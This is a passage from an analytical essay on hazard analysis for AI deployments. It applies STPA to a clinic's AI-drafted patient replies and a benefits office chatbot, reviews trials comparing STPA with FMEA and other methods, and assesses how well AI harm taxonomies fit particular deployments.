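The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe one would not take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller breaks down, its way of making decisions is flawed, another controller gives it a bad instruction, or its process model is wrong. A wrong process model could lead to the blood clot entry as follows.

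A patient has a blood clot that has reached her lungs. She writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since her operation and that she gets out of breath on the stairs. The draft reply expresses sympathy about the calf and recommends rest, but it leaves out her breathing. The nurse, who has 40 messages waiting, reads the draft first and comes to believe that the message is about a strained muscle. She then skims the patient's message to check the draft, finds no contradiction because the patient does have a sore calf, and sends the reply.

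The correct information was on the nurse's screen throughout, but she had largely made up her mind before she read it. Chen and colleagues suspected something similar of the cancer doctors who edited GPT-4's drafts. The scenario leads to a more useful requirement than the inverted sentence did, namely that the nurse must judge how urgent a message is before she sees the draft. This would take time, which the clinic hoped to save by using the drafts, and STPA has no rule for deciding whether the requirement is worth the time.

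Leveson adds that people who supervise automation also need a mental model of the automation itself. A nurse who thinks the drafts cover every symptom will check them less carefully than one who knows that they often omit the last symptom. A nurse's mental model can also go out of date without her noticing if the supplier changes the AI model.

In another scenario, the nurse takes the right action but it has no effect. She passes an urgent message to a doctor who is on leave. Her screen marks the message "passed on", so she moves to the next one. Leveson describes the same flaw in several major accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there relied on a signal about the power supply to a valve, which did not show the valve's position. The clinic's remedy is to display the mark only after a doctor has opened the message.

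Beginners often write down single causes, such as "long queue" or "incomplete draft", instead of scenarios. Leveson and Thomas warn that this essentially reduces the step to an FMEA of single failures. The patient with the clot is harmed by the omission, the queue and the order in which the nurse reads, and a list of separate causes would not show how they combine.

### The same steps at the benefits office

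For the benefits office, the loss is an eligible person going without money, and the hazard is a wrong account of the rules while a deadline is running. The process at the bottom of the diagram is the claim. The manager chooses which official pages the model can search, the model answers questions, and the claimant returns forms and decides whether to appeal.

The claimant is therefore also a controller, and it is his process model that is wrong. One unsafe control action is that the AI model gives a claimant who has been in hospital the rule on late forms without the exception. Another is that the claimant does not appeal when he has a good case. In the loss scenario of the late form, the claimant has no rulebook to check the answer against and no reason to doubt it, and the manager sees a question answered and no complaint.

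| Part of the analysis | Clinic | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Four steps, four types of unsafe control action | The same |
| Model's mistake | Overlooks a fact in the message | The same |
| Loss | Preventable injury | Eligible person without money |
| Who has the wrong process model | Nurse | Claimant |
| Check before anyone acts on the mistake | Nurse reads the draft | None |
| Requirement | Nurse judges urgency before she sees the draft | Staff check answers about deadlines without waiting for complaints |

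The clinic's requirement would be useless at the benefits office, where the model's output reaches the claimant without going through a person. A team that tested only the model would have found the same mistake in both places and might have recommended the same fix for both.

### The case for applying this to AI

Most work on AI safety is about the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give the examples of training models towards desired behaviour, testing them on benchmarks, probing them for known faults and adding filters. Like other safety engineers, they say that good components are necessary for a safe system but not sufficient. By this reasoning, the error rate of the clinic's model measures the model's reliability but does not show what happens to the patients.

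Kroll and colleagues cite a US system that hospitals and insurers could use to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. It used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs than others with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had been concerned about bias but did not see that their choice of measure had introduced it. As in Google's rightsizer, the calculation was correct but used feedback that did not reflect the real state of the process. An analyst who had to write down what information the system needed, and where it would come from, might well have questioned the use of cost.

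STPA also makes it harder for analysts to settle for "human error" as an explanation. Kroll and colleagues describe a nurse whose job has become checking a medical chatbot and who takes the blame when she misses a dangerous recommendation. They compare her with the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had not recognised the woman. People who only watch a machine tend to lose attention, which makes them poor backups. An analyst using STPA would go on to ask why the nurse did not notice the dangerous recommendation. The need for such questions will probably grow, since Leveson expects AI to worsen the problems of operators who already spend most of their time supervising automation.

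Some proponents think that AI researchers are neglecting existing knowledge. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an AI system as technical artefacts, people and institutions together. It argues that neither AI research nor policy has absorbed decades of lessons about software-based automation. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose definition of system safety already includes organisational structures and human factors. The disagreement is therefore over how much of the work should be about people and institutions, since hardly anyone disputes that they matter.

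This argument rests mostly on analogy with aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. It gives good reasons to look beyond the model, but a team could do that without STPA. Judging whether the four steps add anything requires experiments and the published analyses of medical tools, public services and AI agents.

### People as control loops

The diagram shows control actions, feedback and a loosely defined category of other information. A nurse's relationship with her patient does not fit easily into any of these. The patient's message becomes feedback, and the patient's care becomes a controlled process. At the benefits office, a complaint is feedback to the manager, but it may also be a demand that the office has a legal duty to answer. An analyst who draws the complaint only as feedback may ask whether it arrives on time and forget to ask whether the claimant can make the office respond.

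Leveson and Thomas reply that people under someone's control can still disobey. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, for example, but a pilot can disobey an instruction when safety requires it. The diagram shows only that one party can direct another, and in later steps the analyst asks what happens if the other refuses. This answers the objection that STPA treats people as machines. It is less convincing on power, because the analyst still has to decide whom to place above whom. The claimant could appear at the bottom as someone who receives answers or near the top as someone who can appeal, and the analyst would ask different questions in each case.

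Some causes of accidents are also hard to turn into controls. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a safety culture as something an organisation can install, like an operating system. A clinic can write a rule that lets a junior nurse overrule a doctor's decision to wait, but whether she dares to use it depends on what happened to the last nurse who did. STPA can include her reluctance in a loss scenario, but a requirement such as "nurses must feel free to object" does not remove it.

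### The analyst's choices

Leveson criticised chain-of-events models in 2004 for being subjective. Before a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, the pilot asked to approach by a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R", which selected a different beacon. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for why the pilot asked for one beacon and selected another, from pilot error to the lack of a single international standard. Which explanation an investigator chooses may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

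STPA has a similar problem, because its findings depend on what the analysts include in the system. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend including the parts that its designers can influence. If the clinic's team treats the hospital as outside the system, the late letter is something the clinic has to live with. If the team includes the hospital, sending the letter is a control action, and the team could require the hospital to send it on the day of discharge. If the team leaves out the manager, it may never consider her one-hour promise.

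Some errors in the diagram do little damage. If the team treats the model's draft as feedback to the nurse instead of as a control action, it will still ask what happens when a draft is missing, but in the fourth step, when it considers missing feedback, instead of the third. If the team finds a dangerous action that matches none of its hazards, a hazard is probably missing from the list. There is no such clear sign when a whole controller is missing from the diagram.

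*Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), a blog post about a workshop, records the impression that accidents can usually be traced to hazards the designer did not control. After an accident, analysts can nearly always name a constraint that would have prevented it. STAMP can therefore be used to explain a wide range of accidents, so a convincing explanation is only weak evidence that a team would have found the constraint beforehand.

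Choosing the losses may be the hardest part of applying STPA to AI. Nearly everyone agrees that a plane should not crash, but *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that people dispute what counts as harm from AI and that it often depends on context. It proposes adapting STPA to AI for this reason. At the benefits office, the finance department may count a payment to an ineligible person as a loss. A team that lists only that loss would treat an answer that discourages a doubtful claim as a safeguard, while a team that lists only the claimant's loss would treat the same answer as a hazard. Both teams could carry out the four steps correctly and reach opposite requirements, so the outcome depends partly on whether any claimants helped list the losses.

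## Experiments and side-by-side trials of the methods

Two teams can follow the same steps and reach opposite requirements, so a fair comparison has to separate the quality of a method from the skill of the people using it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) attempted this with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They compared FMEA and STPA with fault tree analysis, an older method in which the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it.

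The students had some experience with software in machines but little with safety analysis. They worked in three groups of seven on the software for a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. Each group used every method once and analysed every system once, so a strong group could not improve the results of only one method. For each task, a group had two hours of training and then two hours to write a shared list of safety requirements.

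| Average per group report | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of all types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

The differences in effectiveness were statistically significant for every pair of methods. If STPA and FMEA were equally effective, a gap as large as the one between them would appear about two times in 100 (p = 0.021). STPA also took significantly longer than FMEA (p = 0.006). In questionnaires, the students rated the three methods about equally easy to use and understand, although they found fault trees and FMEA tables easier to draw than STPA's diagrams. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner write in their abstract that the methods did not differ in applicability, but in their test results, students rated STPA significantly more applicable to software than FMEA (p = 0.003).

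In Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's comparison, STPA took 23% longer than FMEA but produced 36% more requirements, so it yielded slightly more per minute. They still call STPA less efficient because it was slower. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

The result rests on only three group reports per method, and there was no list of correct requirements to compare them with, so the "share of all requirements" is a share of what the groups themselves wrote. The three averages add up to exactly 100%, so either no two groups wrote the same requirement or the total counted shared ones more than once. In both cases, a group could raise its score just by writing more requirements. The types of requirement are also a slightly biased measure, because Abdulkhaleq and Wagner took some of them from Leveson's own classification of control flaws.

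### Brakes and a model boat

STPA and FMEA found similar numbers of hazards in a trial on a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. *Hazard Analysis of Collision Avoidance System using STPA* (Sulaman, Abbas and colleagues, 2014) listed 22 hazards. For *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), a different analyst carried out an FMEA on the same system without looking at the earlier results, and listed 21. Both papers use "hazard" loosely, for failure modes and unsafe control actions. The researchers counted 13 hazards on both lists, 8 only on the FMEA list and 9 only on the STPA list. They thought the two analyses had taken about the same effort, but they estimated this afterwards.

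The hazards that only one method found are more informative than the totals. Only the STPA list included a false collision signal that makes the car brake for no reason. The FMEA list included an attacker who imitates a sensor and a failure of the switch from automatic to manual braking, both missing from the STPA list. The switch failure tied for the highest risk priority number in the analysis. STPA gave fuller accounts of causes, while FMEA gave a ranking, which is not part of STPA.

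The analysts also differed in experience. The one who did the FMEA had 20 years in industry, while the one who evaluated STPA had five years in research. If STPA is the better method, this difference could have hidden its advantage.

*Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined a system closer to AI. Revolt was a three-metre model of a planned autonomous ship, though people still operated it remotely at that stage. The study applied three methods that cover both accidents and attacks: a variant of FMEA, STPA with its security extension, and CHASSIS, which applies HAZOP guide words to diagrams of how people use a system. Excluding time spent choosing safeguards, the FMEA variant took 55 hours and STPA took 82, including 30 to draw the control structure.

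Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can reveal more hazards than the FMEA variant, but they give examples rather than totals. The FMEA variant mostly identified failures of single components, such as a lost connection. With STPA, they noticed that an operator could set a route and launch position while the dock was busy with other ships and had not given permission, a hazard that can occur without any component failing. But they had concentrated the FMEA on the boat's onboard computer, so some of STPA's advantage probably came from looking at more of the system. They also did the FMEA first, and could use what they learned about the boat in the later analyses.

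*A Comparative Study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E Method* avoids that last problem by having a separate team apply each method. It compares an extended STPA with the newer UFoI-E method on a conceptual autonomous ship. Because the teams differed, differences in the results may not come from the methods.

### What STPA's developers claim

The *STPA Handbook* makes a much stronger claim than any of these trials supports. In its introduction, Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and other older methods, and that in all of them STPA found every causal scenario the older methods found, identified many more, and required much less time and far fewer resources. The only evidence they cite is a collection of presentations from STPA workshops at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). An earlier guide, *STPA Primer*, describes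 the causes found with STPA as a "superset" of those found with other techniques.

The independent trials give the most support to the claim that STPA finds more than the other methods. It did so in Stuttgart and perhaps on the boat, but hardly at all on the collision system. The STPA list there lacked eight of FMEA's hazards, which does not fit the claim that STPA finds everything the others find. The trials give the least support to the claim that STPA takes less time and effort, since it was slower in Stuttgart and on the boat and took about the same effort on the collision system.

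Leveson and Thomas could reply that these trials were small and the analysts inexperienced. An FMEA team has to consider how every part could fail, even if most of the failures are harmless. An STPA team follows only causes that lead to a hazard, and can stop once it has a good way to prevent them. This could save a lot of work on an aircraft with many thousands of parts, but a trial on one braking system would not show that saving. The objection about inexperience is also fair, because Sulaman, Abbas and their colleagues had at most five years in the field and relied on their own reading of the STPA guidelines, although no trial could count against the method if every missed hazard were blamed on the analyst.

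Sulaman and colleagues point out that most earlier comparisons of STPA with older methods came from people involved in developing it. Some of these compared STPA with analyses that professionals had produced for real use, which is a better test than a classroom exercise. Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and found 19 safety requirements that were missing from two official documents. Ishimatsu and colleagues compared STPA with the fault trees used to certify a Japanese cargo spacecraft, and found all the causes in the fault trees as well as others in the software and system design. However, adding to an analysis is easier than writing the first one, and the developers of STPA knew their method unusually well.

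Evidence from the nuclear industry also gives some support to STPA. At Finland's Loviisa power plant, analysts applied STPA to a backup cooling system and found every hazard scenario that earlier work with FMEA and other methods had identified, but they had trouble fitting the results into the plant's established way of calculating risk.

Leveson and Thomas write in the Handbook that in some cases, analysts did not know about an accident that had already happened, and only those using STPA found its cause. Blind tests like these have a known answer to check the results against, unlike a count of hazards. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a slide presentation, lists a blind study of this kind by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research organisation. It concerned a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which pumps water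 into the reactor in an emergency.

However, it matters who the analysts were. A meeting transcript from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, lists a John Thomas among EPRI's representatives. If he is the Handbook's co-author and worked on the blind study, the STPA side may have had one of the world's leading experts in the method. EPRI concluded from its own research on digital plant controls that no single method was adequate for them.

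### Whether a second team would find the same hazards

Two teams that apply FMEA to the same process can find very different failures, which makes either team's list less reassuring. At two English hospitals in the same group, Shebl and colleagues had two teams carry out separate FMEAs on the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that need careful monitoring. The teams divided the process into the same five main steps and each identified 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Their risk priority numbers also differed so much that the hospitals' priorities would have depended on which team they followed.

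Shebl and colleagues also checked the lists against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were doses that patients never received, the most common type of incident in the reports. Surprisingly, both teams missed this type. HAZOP's guide word "no" and STPA's "absent" would both prompt analysts to consider a missing dose, but so would the old military advice for FMEA, which covers items that fail to operate when they should. The gap may therefore have more to do with how the hospital teams used FMEA than with FMEA itself.

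The teams' occurrence scores did not match the incident reports well either. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Hospital staff do not report every mistake, so the reports may make failures look rarer than they are. Still, the comparison gives little reason to trust the scores.

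*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff members used a healthcare version of FMEA, and five others with matching jobs used SWIFT, a faster relative of HAZOP in which a facilitator prompts the team with guide words and "what if" questions. Both groups had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the work.

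The FMEA group listed 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT group listed 61 in two hours. On each list, fewer than half of the risks had a full or partial match on the other list. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group thought most serious, five had a partial match on the SWIFT list and none had a full match.

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, with a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. A biologist catches some fish, marks them, puts them back and counts the marked fish in a second catch. The fewer there are, the more fish the lake probably holds. The method gave an estimate of about 190 risks for the service, of which the two groups together had found roughly 110. The true number could well be higher, because the method assumes that all risks are equally easy to find. In practice both groups tend to notice the obvious ones,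 which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Both groups also missed risks that the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a central problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The diagram showed only work that the service controlled, so no step in it prompted either group to consider this problem. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the structure of the analysis, and the risk never reached the final list.

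There seems to be no published test in which separate teams repeat the same HAZOP. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* compares STPA with two other methods that treat people and technology as one system. All three had weak to moderate stability and accuracy in predicting risks, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA's developers seem to recognise that its results depend on the analyst. *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of MIT slides on a more formal way to write loss scenarios, lists "less dependence on who is doing the analysis" as a benefit.

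Low agreement between teams also affects how the other trials should be interpreted. Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA complement each other because each revealed hazards the other missed. But the two hospital teams used the same method and shared only about a third of their entries, while the two collision analyses used different methods and shared about 60%. An organisation that wants to find more hazards might do as well with a second team as with a second method. The trials do not show which would be better, because none had several teams apply each method to the same system.

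### Why a longer list may not be a better one

The number of hazards on a list depends on how finely the analyst divides them. At the clinic, "the draft recommends rest to a patient who needs urgent care" could be one entry, or ten entries for ten different symptoms. The longer list would be more useful for testing the model, but it would not mean that the analyst had found nine more problems.

The same difficulty affects the collision system. Three of the 22 entries on the STPA list describe the system failing to reduce engine power, one for each signal that might be missing. Sulaman and colleagues matched one of these to two entries on the FMEA list and counted the other two as hazards that only STPA had found. They also matched a broad STPA entry, on wrong calculations of the vehicle's status and the chance of a collision, to two narrower FMEA entries. As a result, the shared hazards take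 up 13 entries on the FMEA list but only 11 on the STPA list. This is why they write that 9 hazards were unique to STPA, while their table shows 11.

Matching two lists of risks takes judgment. When two of the researchers in the warfarin study independently decided which risks were the same, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.48). They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. Stricter researchers might have reported less overlap and estimated a higher total.

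A count also gives every entry the same weight, although the analysts themselves rated three of STPA's 22 hazards as negligible. A long list may include hazards that could never happen or that nobody could act on. Sulaman and colleagues define an effective method as one that identifies many relevant hazards and few irrelevant ones, but they do not report how many of the identified hazards were irrelevant. If a nurse has an hour to review the clinic's analysis, 20 weak entries could keep her from reaching the one about blood clots.

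Comparisons with real incidents are more useful than comparisons of hazard counts, even when there are only 22 incidents. The hospitals can use the seven missed doses to identify a specific gap and close it. A car manufacturer can learn almost nothing from a difference between 21 and 22 hazards.

### How far the results apply to AI

The collision system differs greatly from a language model used in a clinic. Its analysts had a diagram of known components and worked through 14 commands or events, each with a narrow purpose. A brake signal can be absent, late or wrong, but a language model can also give a persuasive account of the wrong illness. None of the trials tested how well a method works on output as varied as language.

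The collision system also involves people very little. Neither analysis produced a hazard that the researchers classed as human error, which they suggest is because the driver has so little to do. At the clinic, by contrast, the nurse's queue and the manager's promises were among the main sources of hazards. The car trial is therefore a poor test of STPA's supposed strength in analysing people and organisations. It may understate STPA's advantage for AI systems, but it provides no evidence of one.

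Torkildson and colleagues think that none of their three methods would be sufficient for a system that can learn, and that its operators would have to keep verifying it as it learned. In their slides, they write, "None will work, all need to be adapted". They still expect STPA and CHASSIS to do better than FMEA, because people can describe how a system operates without knowing how it works inside. The clinic's control structure, for example, would stay the same if the supplier replaced the model. This expectation is reasonable, but the trial on the boat could not test it because the boat could not learn.

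The hospital trials are probably the best guide to AI deployments like the clinic. They involved records, handovers between services, and staff who had never used the methods. A clinic that introduces AI-drafted replies will still have all of these, along with a model whose mistakes are harder to predict than a pharmacist's. Two teams are unlikely to agree more closely about the model than the hospital teams did about antibiotics.

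No one in these trials worked from a general list of harms, so the results cannot show whether any of the methods is better than a taxonomy. The Stuttgart design would suit that comparison if it had a fourth group, a fourth system, and as much training in the taxonomy as in the other methods. Preferably, there would also be a known accident for the groups to find.

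## How well general harm taxonomies fit particular deployments

Most general harm taxonomies are based on earlier papers, and a few on records of real incidents. They are developed without visits to the clinic or benefits office that may later use them, so their headings are broad enough to cover many kinds of deployment. A risk that someone has already described nearly always fits under one of these headings. It is harder to tell whether the headings help people notice risks in the first place.

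### The main lists

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, based at MIT, which Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) describe in *The AI Risk Repository*. They screened 7,945 titles and abstracts, read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 that experts had recommended. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted them using two taxonomies. The Causal Taxonomy classifies risks by their cause (a human, an AI system or "other"), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The Domain Taxonomy has seven domains, such as "misinformation", and about two dozen subdomains. They left 13% of the risks without a domain, mostly because the original text lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

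The MIT AI Risk Repository changes often. Its *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version with nine more source documents and about 200 more risks. Its *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes an online tool for browsing the Repository, where users choose a domain and see its risks, recorded incidents and governance documents side by side.

Suppose the clinic's manager wants to classify the draft that recommends rest to a patient with signs of a blood clot. In the Causal Taxonomy, she would record the cause as an AI system, the outcome as unintentional and the timing as after deployment, as she would for most chatbot mistakes. In the Domain Taxonomy, she could choose "false or misleading information", "lack of capability or robustness", or "overreliance and unsafe use", whose description mentions medical emergencies. All three are defensible, but the first two would lead her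 to examine the model, while the third would lead her to examine what the nurse did.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a shorter list, AI 600-1, in July 2024. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, describes it as a generative AI companion, for use in all sectors, to NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. As of May 2026, NIST had not replaced the main framework, according to the online summary *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*. The list has twelve risks, including "confabulation" (confident false output), "data privacy" and "human-AI configuration" (how people and the system work together). According to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, it also offers more than 200 actions that developers can take. These actions are the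 same for a clinic and a bank.

Two academic lists have influenced many of the others. Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published the first in 2022, after reviewing the literature on language models. Its six groups range from "representation and toxicity" to "socioeconomic and environmental harms". Slattery and colleagues used it as the starting point for their Domain Taxonomy. Weidinger and colleagues later added three layers at which to look for a harm: the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. Shelby and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 papers and identified five groups of harm, which concern how a system portrays people, what it gives or denies them, how well it works for them, how it affects their relationships, and what it does to society. At the clinic, the third group would prompt the manager to check whether drafts are worse for patients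 who write poor English.

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 1,500 recorded incidents and issues as well as earlier lists. Over 25 volunteers repeatedly labelled incidents, compared their labels and rewrote any definitions that had led to disagreement. The resulting taxonomy has nine categories and 69 sub-categories, written for the general public. A claimant at the benefits office could probably use it to describe what happened to him.

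None of these lists has an obvious category for the harm to the man with chest pain who writes to the clinic when he would once have called an ambulance. "Overreliance" is the closest, but he relied on the manager's promise of a quick reply and may not know that the clinic uses AI. AI made possible the change in service that harmed him, but the lists classify harms from AI itself.

### Twenty-six workers and 130 risks

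The most direct evidence on fit comes from *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, August 2026), a study of AI agents. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write 8,356 short accounts of what could go wrong when an agent takes on or assists with a particular job task. They then built a taxonomy around these accounts and 233 recorded incidents and failures, starting from an existing list of generative AI harms in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025).

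To test the new taxonomy, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker received five risk scenarios that had not been used to build the taxonomy. Some came from a language model and others from incident databases, and each included the job and the task. Workers sorted every scenario with three taxonomies, shown in random order under neutral names, and could answer "no good fit". After using each taxonomy, they rated its ease of use from 1 to 7.

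| Taxonomy | Categories | Sub-categories | No good fit | Average ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Malfa and colleagues | 15 | 44 | 2.3% | 5.75 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | 48 | 3.8% | 5.46 |
| AI Risk Repository (domains) | 7 | 23 | 3.1% | Not in the main text |

The shares of poor fits are calculated from the paper's "classification success rates", assuming that success means any answer except "no good fit" and that the rates are listed in the same order as the taxonomies. The poor fits amount to 3, 5 and 4 scenarios out of 130. With numbers this small, the workers' answers are no reason to prefer one taxonomy to another on fit.

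The difference in ease between the first two taxonomies was statistically significant (p = 0.027) but small. It may also be less certain than it looks, because the test treated the 130 ratings as independent although each worker supplied five. When La Malfa and colleagues compared the same two taxonomies scenario by scenario, theirs won 54 comparisons, lost 30 and tied 46. They report this as a preference in 64% of comparisons, but that figure excludes ties, and the share falls to 42% when ties are included.

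Only about 3% of the scenarios had no good fit in the Repository, but the workers put 52% of them under one heading, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", which Slattery and colleagues had added to Weidinger's list. Counting every answer under that heading as a poor fit would raise the Repository's share from 3% to about 55%, which is too high because some of the scenarios did describe technical failures. Still, a taxonomy can have a low rate of "no good fit" simply because one of its categories is very large. La Malfa and colleagues left the Repository out of their scenario-by-scenario comparison for this reason.

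A family doctor in the study, whose scenario involved the wrong medication, found that the workplace taxonomy captured the danger to the patient, while the Repository emphasised the technical failure. The clinic's manager would have the same trouble with the blood clot, because "AI system failure" is accurate but would not help her decide whether to change the model, the nurse's screen or the doctor's schedule.

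La Malfa and colleagues tested their own taxonomy under conditions that favoured it. They had designed it for workplace agents and tested it on risks from workplace agents, whereas Li and colleagues had designed theirs for generative AI in general. A language model wrote many of the test risks and most of the scenarios that La Malfa and colleagues used to develop their taxonomy. The small advantage they found is therefore weak evidence that the new taxonomy is better, though it suggests that people find headings easier to use when the headings name consequences at work.

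The same problem affects their comparison with ten other classifications, including the Repository and Shelby's list. They checked how many of their own 15 categories each one covered. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, but none fully covered "operational failures", such as a halted production line, and eight omitted that category. This gap matters to a company that wants to keep its business running. But a taxonomy nearly always covers its own categories best, and checking the workplace taxonomy against the other classifications' categories could have shown what it lacks.

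A more basic limit is that every worker started with a risk somebody else had already written down, so they only had to recognize where it belonged. At the clinic, the difficult part was noticing that when a draft is missing, an emergency waits behind cases with finished drafts. Anyone who had noticed that could have found a heading for it. The study therefore provides considerable evidence about how clear the labels are, but almost none about how many hazards a team would find with them.

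### How well the lists cover recorded incidents

Recorded incidents make a better test, because they happened and most were not written up to suit a taxonomy. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving generative AI from two public databases. They started with the combined harm lists of Weidinger and Abercrombie, and two researchers labelled each incident with up to two harms. They had to add one new harm, "overburdening ecosystems", which covers cases such as magazines that closed their online submissions because editors could not cope with the volume of AI-written stories. They also turned privacy from a single harm into a category of its own.

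Abercrombie and colleagues' list fitted the 499 incidents well, with only one new harm found, partly because they had developed it from one of the two databases that Li and colleagues then used. Li and colleagues also revised their definitions as they went, which is reasonable when building a taxonomy but makes their study a weak test of how well the list covers harms.

Existing lists of causes fit less well. Li and colleagues started from a taxonomy of engineering failures and found that many incidents fell outside it because the problem was how people had used the system. They recorded malicious use in 198 incidents and hallucination, in which a model presents false claims as fact, in 56. Many incidents involved more than one cause. When lawyers submitted invented material to a court, the harm required both the model's error and the lawyers' failure to check it. The clinic's blood clot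 case has the same structure. Li and colleagues could record both causes in the court case because they already knew what had happened, but a team working through a list beforehand would find "hallucination" and "improper use" as separate entries and would have to connect them itself.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) fits all 133 incidents that a public database had recorded over less than six months into its own taxonomy, with 61% under misuse and 27% under unreliable outputs. Full coverage is easy to achieve when two categories hold nearly nine in ten cases, and it gives a deployer little information. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents from the news, has headings that closely resemble the Repository's. Its most common heading, "lack of capability or robustness" (about 20%), covers a very mixed set of failures.

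In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) consider it an open problem whether incident categories can be complete and free of overlap without being too coarse to be informative. The AI Incident Database, one of the main public records, hosts several taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Sidhu and colleagues see some benefit in having several, since a list of causes and a list of harms are useful for different questions. They also point out that taxonomies become outdated. For example, a taxonomy organised by technology and designed before the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other".

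A taxonomy could match every recorded incident and still miss hazards that nobody records. Both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear. Journalists are also more likely to report deepfakes of politicians than mistakes in office work. The claimant's lost benefit, for example, would not be in any database. A taxonomy therefore probably covers the hazards of a deployment like the benefits office less well than it covers recorded incidents.

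One response is to build lists from the failures of a narrower class of systems. *RealHarm* (2025) derives ten hazard categories from public reports of AI chatbot failures, taking the point of view of the deploying organisation. It argues that lists based on regulation, company policy and theory may miss the ways systems actually fail. Its categories should suit the benefits office better than a list that also covers weapons and mass unemployment, though they leave out kinds of failure that were never publicly reported.

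### Harms that engineers leave out

The best argument for taxonomies is that people who build systems tend to think of a narrow set of problems. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the documents that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face. They compared these with an earlier version of the Repository, as a record of researchers' concerns, and with 869 incidents. The figures are shares of all the entries from each source:

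| Type of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical limits. Overreliance, which at the clinic means a nurse trusting the drafts too much, made up about one in 170 of their entries. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, about 85% had no real content there, usually because the developer had left the template blank. Rao and colleagues also found entries as vague as "makes mistakes".

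The comparison is a little unfair to engineers, because a developer who uploads a model doesn't know who will use it, and many uploads are minor variants of other people's models. A team analysing a particular clinic, with a nurse taking part, would probably think of overreliance without a list. The low figure for malicious use is more worrying, since staff who want a system to work may not spend much time imagining a stranger who wants to abuse it. Researchers also gave malicious use and misinformation smaller shares than they have among incidents, but both are headings in the Repository, so a reader who works through it will come to them.

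Taxonomies also help teams remember people who never use the system. Li and colleagues found that most of the incidents they studied harmed such people, including victims of fraud and the subjects of fake images. The clinic's team listed two losses in its STPA, both suffered by patients. With a taxonomy, it might also ask whether the supplier trains its models on patients' messages, or whether a fraudster could imitate the clinic's new style of reply to get patients' details. Some teams have used taxonomies in this way to fill in STPA's list of losses.

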